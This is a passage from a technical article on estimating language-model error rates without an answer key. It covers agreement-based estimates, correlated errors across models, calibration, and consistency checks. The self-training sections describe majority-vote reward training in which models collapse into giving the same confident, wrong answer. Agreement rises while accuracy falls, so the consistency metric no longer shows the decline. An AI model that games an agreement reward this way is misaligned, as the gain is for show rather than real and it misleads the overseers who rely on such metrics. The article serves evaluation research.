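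The tester can't tell from the agreement rates that the models' errors are not independent. All three models agree on 75.7% of the questions, exactly as they would with independent errors at a rate of 8.9%. On the rest, one model disagrees with the other two, and each model is the odd one out on 8.1% of all questions. Each model's error rate is 8.1% if the majority is always right and 91.9% if it is always wrong. Without assuming independence, the data fit any error rate between these two. A fourth model of the same kind would help a little, since two-against-two splits would occur on 4.4% of questions instead of the 3.9% that independence predicts, but the tester would need thousands of questions to detect that difference reliably.

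Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived the three-model solution and tested it on real classifiers. Their data came from NELL, a system that learned from web pages how to categorize noun phrases, for example whether "Monongahela" is a river. They used 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled phrases each, and used the labels only to check the estimates. One classifier relied on the adjectives that occur with a phrase, another on the verbs, and the third on the other words. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range of 0% to 50%. NELL's developers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent, but joint errors were still roughly nine times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

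Platanios and colleagues then dropped the strict assumption. They searched for error rates that matched all the agreement rates, stayed below 50%, and made the errors as close to independent as possible. With a fourth classifier based on spelling, the average miss fell to 0.5 points. In a second test, classifiers predicted from brain scans which of two story passages a person was reading. The average miss was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11.0 points with four.

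These estimates are good, but they are not upper bounds. For the three models that fail together on a tenth of the questions, the method would again return 8.9%, because that estimate fits the agreement rates without any dependence between the models. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general agreement formula but calls its use for independent classifiers flawed and logically inconsistent.

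Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined agreement between classifiers with logical rules such as "nothing belongs to both of these categories". Such rules can expose errors that all the classifiers share. The resulting estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four data sets.

### Two rules that see different evidence

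Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, had earlier derived a true upper bound on error from disagreement. In co-training, two rules classify the same example from different evidence. For example, one rule might look only at a phrase, and the other only at the surrounding words, to decide whether the phrase refers to a person, an organization or a place. The central assumption is that the phrase and its surroundings are unrelated among examples with the same correct label. Only the label can then make the two rules agree more often than chance.

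Take the examples to which the second rule gives a certain label, and let *d* be the share of them on which the first rule disagrees. If *d* is below one half for every label and the sample is large, then the first rule's error rate on examples that truly have that label is at most

*d*/(1 − 2*d*).

The proof first shows that, under the independence assumption, at least a share 1 − 2*d* of the examples that the second rule gives this label really have it. The first rule makes mistakes on those examples at its usual rate, and each mistake is a disagreement, so its error rate multiplied by 1 − 2*d* can't exceed *d*. With 5% disagreement, the error rate is at most about 5.6%. For smaller samples, the theorem adds a margin that grows with the length of the rules, because someone who searches through enough complicated rules will find two that agree by luck.

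The bound holds only up to a relabelling of the classes. Two rules that label every person a place and every place a person agree with each other as often as two correct rules do, so the tester needs a few labelled examples to tell which pair they have.

Dasgupta and colleagues say that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice. It fits poorly when a language model answers two paraphrases of a question, because both answers depend on the same knowledge. Suppose both answers are wrong on 10% of questions, and each is independently wrong on 1% of the rest. If the errors are spread evenly over the labels, the answers disagree 1.8% of the time and the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.8%, but the true error rate is 10.9%.

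### How often different models make the same mistake

Even models from different developers will almost always be wrong together more often than if their errors were independent, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each wrong 1% of the time on easy questions and 19% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each model's overall error rate is 10%, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 1.8%, even if their errors on any given question are independent. With three such models, the agreement formula gives an error rate of 9% instead of 10%.

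The overlap between real models is larger than that. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

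Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong options attract almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and estimated chance agreement for each pair from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on the same question. Their score is 0 if a pair shares errors only as often as chance predicts and 1 if it shares all of them. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much smaller their texts became when compressed together rather than separately. The shared-error score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models about halves the excess overlap.

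A majority vote does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Two studies of consistent errors seem to disagree about how much these errors overlap between models. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 cases from their financial test. Both models were consistently wrong in 159 cases, 3.54 times the paper's figure of 45 for models that fail independently. The paper does not explain which errors the 45 covers, and the true multiple may be higher. A figure of 45 would fit two models that are each wrong in about 10% of cases, but each model was consistently wrong in only about 5%,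 which would produce about 12 shared cases by chance.

Tan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that consistent errors rarely overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. But this figure is a share of one model's errors, whereas 3.54 is a multiple of chance, and a small overlap can still be far above chance. If Llama made consistent errors on 2.7% of all the questions, for example, independence would predict an overlap of at most 2.7%, and 9.6% would be at least 3.5 times as much.

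The tests also differed, since Tan and colleagues used free-text questions and most of the financial questions were multiple-choice, where two wrong answers are more likely to match. The models differed too, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that newer, more accurate models share more errors.

Even a modest-looking overlap in errors can make the agreement formula underestimate error rates. If three yes/no models each have an error rate of 10%, and each pair is wrong together 3.54 times as often as expected by chance, the formula gives 6.9%. Ding also found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance, but only for the two smaller of the three sizes compared.

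A second model can still help find individual errors. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) detected more errors when they compared a model's answers with those of another model, which in some cases was weaker. To save money, their two-stage version uses the second model only when the first model's samples partly disagree. It therefore accepts highly consistent answers without checking them against the second model, even when they are wrong.

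### Using disagreement as an estimate of error

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, disagreement can estimate its error rate even when errors are not independent. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in the randomness of their training, and measured how often each pair disagreed about unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate. When both classifiers had learned from the same images, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

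They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the training runs, taken together, are calibrated. Suppose 80% of runs label a picture as a cat and 20% as a dog. Calibration means that, over all pictures with this split, the more popular answer is right 80% of the time and the less popular one 20%. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen runs disagree.

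The equality disappears if the calibration does. The table keeps the 80/20 split, so disagreement is 32% in every row:

| How often the more popular answer is right | Error rate of a single run |
|---|---|
| Always | 20% |
| 80% of the time (calibrated) | 32% |
| Half the time | 50% |
| Never | 80% |

In the top row, 20% and 80% are the lower and upper bounds that the yes/no formula for repeated samples gives when *I* = 0.32. The calibration assumption narrows this range to a single value.

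Jiang and colleagues also proved that the error rate and the disagreement rate differ, on average, by at most the calibration error, which measures how far the runs' probabilities are from the true frequencies. The disagreement rate plus the calibration error is therefore an upper bound on the error rate. But Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that measuring the calibration error on new data requires labels. This makes the method circular, and Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about it to their final version after reading a draft of the criticism.

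A tester could instead measure calibration on old data, but this requires assuming that calibration stays the same. Kirsch and Gal found that it got worse as the classifiers disagreed more, even on data like the training data. An estimate of the error rate is most useful when the classifiers disagree more. Jiang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar data were mixed. They trained classifiers on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For classifiers that had already learned from a large general collection of images, the equality held approximately, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

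The two rates can also match without calibration. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four questions. Two models are both right on one question and both wrong on another, and each is right alone on one of the remaining two. Each model's error rate is 50%, and so is their disagreement rate, even though the comparison model is completely certain of answers that are right only half the time. By the agreement formula, two yes/no models with equal error rates disagree at that same rate whenever they share half of their errors. A match on one data set therefore does not show that the models are calibrated or that the rates will match on another.

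Kirsch and Gal show that the theorem applies to any single model that gives probabilities, so it also covers repeated samples from a language model. In practice, language models often don't meet its condition. In Ding's test on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of samples on average, but that answer was wrong more often than right. In Valentin and colleagues' programming test on MBPP, the mean error was about two and a half times the mean disagreement.

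### Relations that leave few possibilities

Some relations are so restrictive that few sets of answers satisfy them. Suppose a program converts dollars into yen. Converting two amounts separately and adding the results must give the same total as converting their sum. A program that always passes this test must be using a single exchange rate. That rate may be wrong, which would make every conversion wrong, but checking one answer against a known correct conversion is enough to find out.

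The computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a test of this kind that tolerates some violations. In its best-known form, a function *f* takes a string of *n* bits (zeros and ones) and returns a single bit. The function is linear if it returns 1 when there is an odd number of ones in certain fixed positions, and 0 otherwise. The tester picks two strings *x* and *y* at random and checks whether

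*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*),

where the addition is bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. If *f* breaks this relation on a share *V* of all pairs, it differs from some linear function on at most a share *V* of all strings.

A short argument gives a slightly weaker version. For every string *y*, *f*(*x* + *y*) + *f*(*y*) is an estimate of what *f*(*x*) should be. Let *g*(*x*) be the more common of these estimates. Wherever *f*(*x*) differs from *g*(*x*), at least half of the choices of *y* produce a violation, so *f* and *g* differ on at most a fraction 2*V* of the strings. A longer argument proves that *g* is linear if *V* is below 2/9.

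A low violation rate therefore proves that *f* is close to a linear function, but not necessarily the correct one. There are 2ⁿ linear functions, and any two differ on exactly half of the strings. So if the correct function is linear, the error rate of *f* is either at most *V* or within *V* of 50%. With *V* = 2%, that means at most 2% or between 48% and 52%. A few labels can distinguish these two cases. If *f* were close to the wrong function, ten randomly chosen answers would all be correct with probability at most 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.15%.

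The test is powerful because any two different linear functions differ on at least half of all the answers. This minimum distance was only between one and five answers for the common probes in the previous section. Factual questions rarely have this much structure. For example, you can't infer the length of the Nile from whether cats are mammals. The approach therefore suits certain calculations better than general knowledge.

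### Checking the answers that pass

The tester can avoid these assumptions by looking up some of the answers. Including known answers in the probe set raises the lower bound, and checking a random sample of the probes that passed against known answers gives an upper bound.

Let *r* be the error rate among answers in probes that passed and *s* the error rate among answers in probes that failed. If all probes have the same size, the total error rate is

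*e* = (1 − *V*)*r* + *V* × *s*.

The bound *V*/*k* is what remains when *r* is zero and *s* has its smallest possible value, 1/*k*.

Suppose a tester checks 300 randomly chosen answers that passed and finds no errors. If *r* were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that *r* is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* checks without an error give a limit of about 3/*n*. Any errors found raise the limit:

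| Errors among 300 checked answers | Observed rate | Upper limit for *r* (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 17 | 5.7% | 8.4% |

The last row is roughly what a tester would find among the highly consistent answers in the financial study.

A limit on *e* must account for errors in the failed probes as well as the limit on *r*. If 10% of probes fail and the tester knows nothing about the answers in them, all of those answers could be wrong. With *r* at most 1%, the probes that pass add at most 0.9%, so the total error rate is at most 0.9% + 10% = 10.9%. Checking a sample of the failed probes would lower this limit.

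Yes/no questions paired with their negations need no such extra check. For these pairs *s* is always 50%, and checking one answer in a pair that passed shows whether both are right. If 10% of pairs fail and a check of 300 passing pairs finds no errors, the error rate is at least 5% and, with 95% confidence, at most 5.9%. A tester who ignored consistency and checked 300 answers chosen at random from the whole set might find 15 errors, which would give an upper limit of about 7.6%. The same number of labels gives a lower limit with the consistency test because the test has already accounted for most of the errors.

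The advantage shrinks when many errors are consistent, but the upper bound remains valid if the tester samples at random from the probes that passed. If many probes concern the same fact, the tester should sample facts instead of single probes.

The labels also have to be accurate. If a human checker notices only half of the errors, finding none in 300 answers limits the rate of errors the checker would notice to 1%, and so the true rate to about 2%. Using another language model as the checker is riskier, because it may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. Kim and colleagues used leading models' answers in place of an answer key and found that each one overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Each marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

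An upper limit applies only to the kind of question the tester sampled. Even within finance, consistent but wrong answers made up 3.8% of observations on the easier analyst exam and 7.5% on the calculation questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a small labelled sample in each new field before relying on consistency there.

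## Reading the violation rate during self-training

Developers sometimes train a model on its own answers, let it answer again, and repeat. A tester without an answer key can measure the violation rate after each round of this self-training, and a falling rate looks like progress. But the error rate may be rising at the same time. In this example, the tester puts the same yes/no questions and their negations to the model in two rounds:

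| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that break the relation | 20% | 8% |
| Pairs with both answers wrong | 2% | 16% |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 10% | 4% |
| True error rate | 12% | 20% |

The model contradicts itself less often in the later round because more of its wrong answers come in pairs that agree with each other. If the two columns were swapped, the bound would rise from 4% to 10% while the error rate fell from 20% to 12%. A change in the bound therefore doesn't show whether the error rate rose or fell.

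### Proving that the error rate has risen

A tester who knows a model's error rate at the start can use violations to prove that the model has got worse. Suppose the tester grades the model's answers against an answer key before self-training and finds an error rate of 5%. In a later round, the model breaks the relation on 14% of two-answer probes, so its error rate is at least 7% and has risen by at least two percentage points. The tester needs no labels from the later round to show this. A later bound of 4% would not prove that the error rate had risen, even if the bound had been only 1% at the start.

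Both numbers must cover the same mixture of questions. If the 5% covers only the original questions and the 7% covers originals and negations together, the model may have been bad at negations from the beginning.

The tester must also allow for sampling error in both numbers. Suppose the 5% comes from 500 labelled answers, one picked at random from each of 500 probes, and the 14% comes from 500 probes in the later round. If the tester accepts a 2.5% risk that each limit is wrong, an exact binomial calculation gives a starting error rate of at most 7.3% and a later one of at least 5.5%. These ranges overlap, so the rise is unproven. With 4,000 labelled answers and 4,000 later probes, the limits are 5.7% and 6.5%, and the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate has risen. A tester who repeats the comparison after every round has to divide the total 5% risk among the rounds.

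The rule misses many real declines. In Valentin and colleagues' programming test on MBPP, the lower bound was about a fifth of the true error. At that ratio, a model that started with a 5% error rate would have to exceed 25% before the bound proved a decline. As with Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm, the absence of a warning is not evidence that the model is doing well. Violations alone also can't prove that a model has improved, because that requires an upper bound on its later error rate.

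### What rewarding agreement does

The bound becomes less informative when training rewards agreement. Suppose a model answers five paraphrases of a yes/no question and gets three wrong. Its error rate is 60%. At least two answers must change to make all five consistent, so the lower bound is 40%. If training moves every answer to the majority answer, all five will be wrong, and the error rate will rise to 100% while the bound falls to zero. If the model had started with two wrong answers, both the bound and the error rate would have fallen from 40% to zero.

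The most common method of this kind is majority-vote training, which rewards answers that match the model's most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive its effect. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer, and let *β* be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model's previous behaviour. If one round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

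*p*′ = *p* × exp(1/*β*)/(*p* × exp(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

The table applies this to a yes/no question with *β* = 1, assuming that the majority answer stays the same:

| Rounds of training | Probability of majority answer | Disagreement between two samples | Lower bound | Error if majority is right | Error if majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 48% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
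| 2 | 92% | 15% | 8% | 8% | 92% |
| 3 | 97% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 97% |

Disagreement falls in the same way whether the model is learning the right answer or the wrong one. In practice, each update moves the model only part of the way towards the optimum. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

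### Experiments with majority-vote training

Such training can work well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by majority vote over 32 answers to each problem. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on other competition problems. With all three training sets, the model's best accuracy was about double its accuracy before training, and with two of them it roughly matched the best accuracy of the same model trained on correct answers.

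On the third set, DAPO (about 17,400 problems), accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Agreement between the model's answers jumped at the same point, because the model had started to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. A tester who compared only repeated samples would have seen the violation rate fall sharply as the model stopped solving problems.

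He et al. found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards, one based on agreement and four on the model's confidence. Even with their most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

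Rewarding agreement between paraphrases has similar risks. Wang and colleagues trained models on the questions of several tests, without the answers, and then measured their accuracy on the same questions. One method used a majority vote on each question, and another, called Co-Reward, also used votes on a rephrased version:

| Model | Test | Before training | Majority vote | Co-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
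| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 50.7% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 63.5% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 53.6% | 46.0% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 74.0% | 79.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 72.4% | 76.1% | 73.7% |

The same method raised the smallest model's accuracy on one mathematics test and cut it by almost three-quarters on another. When Wang and colleagues trained this model by majority vote on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, agreement approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

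### When it raises accuracy

The main condition is that the model's most common answers are mostly right when self-training starts. This is less likely on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions whose most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. A tester can't check the condition from agreement alone.

Whether majority-vote training works also depends on the model's earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that it helped only models already specialised in mathematics. The others did not improve, or improved briefly and then collapsed. They made the method work for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by first training it on solutions that showed the full reasoning. Training it on only the final solutions to the same problems did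 not help. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text.

The number of training problems also matters. In tests by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more raised agreement without raising accuracy. They suggest that a small set changes the model less overall. In one test, they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model give the wrong answers more consistently, but its accuracy on two other sets of problems improved. So even a known rise in error on the training problems doesn't show that the model has got worse on others.

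He and colleagues propose running a short self-training test and recording when training collapses, because models that last longer gain more from later training on correct answers. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse by how often the vote-based reward matches the true reward, which a tester can't measure without a key.

Some changes to the method delay or prevent a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues got stable training by taking the votes once, from the original model, instead of updating them as the model changed. Training on the one-third of problems with the largest majorities also helped. Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, and it raised the smallest model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro mathematics from 39.5% to 45.3% instead of cutting it to 10.9%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another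 method, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the method's reward still depends on the model's own answers.

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the point at which a much larger model would collapse is uncertain.

### Models that check their own work

Many systems have a model review its own output, for example by looking for bugs in code it has just written. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were consistent between producing and reviewing. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct option, and then answers the new question. If it picks another option, it has made a mistake in rewriting or answering the question.

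The models did worst when Mancoridis and Hitzig asked them for a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning was incomplete. The two steps agreed in 46% of cases. If "incomplete" has a clear meaning, at least one step failed in each of the other 54%, so the average failure rate per step was at least 27%.

They then looked at 215 mistakes in medical conversations that clinicians had confirmed. More consistent models tended to repeat more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a consistency score 0.21 higher (one standard deviation) went with about 26% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, however, greater consistency on a medical topic did not predict more mistakes on that topic.

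The evidence for the pattern is weak. It comes from at most ten models, and the result (*p* = 0.036) is no longer statistically significant without the test of incomplete reasoning (*p* = 0.24). The choice of mistakes may also have affected the comparison, because *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) drew them from a larger set that had been reproduced by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which were among the models compared. Mancoridis and Hitzig also did not train any models, so their study does not show that making a model more consistent causes more mistakes. It does give developers a reason not to choose between models on consistency alone.

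### Held-out probes, new relations and fresh labels

One safeguard is to keep some probes out of training. If the violation rate falls on the training questions but not on the held-out ones, the model has become more consistent only on the questions it was trained on. But held-out probes of the same kind can't detect when a model has become more consistent in general without becoming more accurate. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model gave nearly the same final answer to every problem, so it would probably also pass a paraphrase test on new problems.

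Testing a relation that training did not reward can expose this habit. For example, if the tester changes a number in a problem so that the correct answer must change, a model that always gives the same answer will fail. Such relations can also reveal side effects, as they did with ArbitrageForecaster.

Suppose a tester asks about one fact in five wordings and about its negation in five more, and training moves each group of five towards its own majority:

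| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the fact | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Wrong answers about the negation | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| True error rate | 50% | 50% |
| Lower bound from paraphrases alone | 40% | 0% |
| Lower bound from paraphrases and negation | 50% | 50% |

The training removes every contradiction between paraphrases without reducing the error rate, and checking the negation relation reveals this. The check would fail if the majority were wrong in both groups, because all ten answers would then become wrong but consistent with each other. The negation relation also has to stay out of development. If developers keep whichever version of the model violates it least, they select for consistency on that relation too.

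A tester who wants to prove that the error rate has risen should use relations that training did not reward, because the bound from a rewarded relation tends towards zero whatever happens to the error rate.

Only fresh labels can show that the error rate has fallen. In the example at the start of this section, grading 300 random answers in each round would reveal about 36 errors in the early round and 60 in the later one. That difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester can also label a sample of the answers that passed the consistency tests.

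Labels can also help developers decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best. But developers who choose the version that scores highest on a labelled set will tend to overestimate its accuracy, because part of the score may be luck. They need labels for other problems to measure its error rate.
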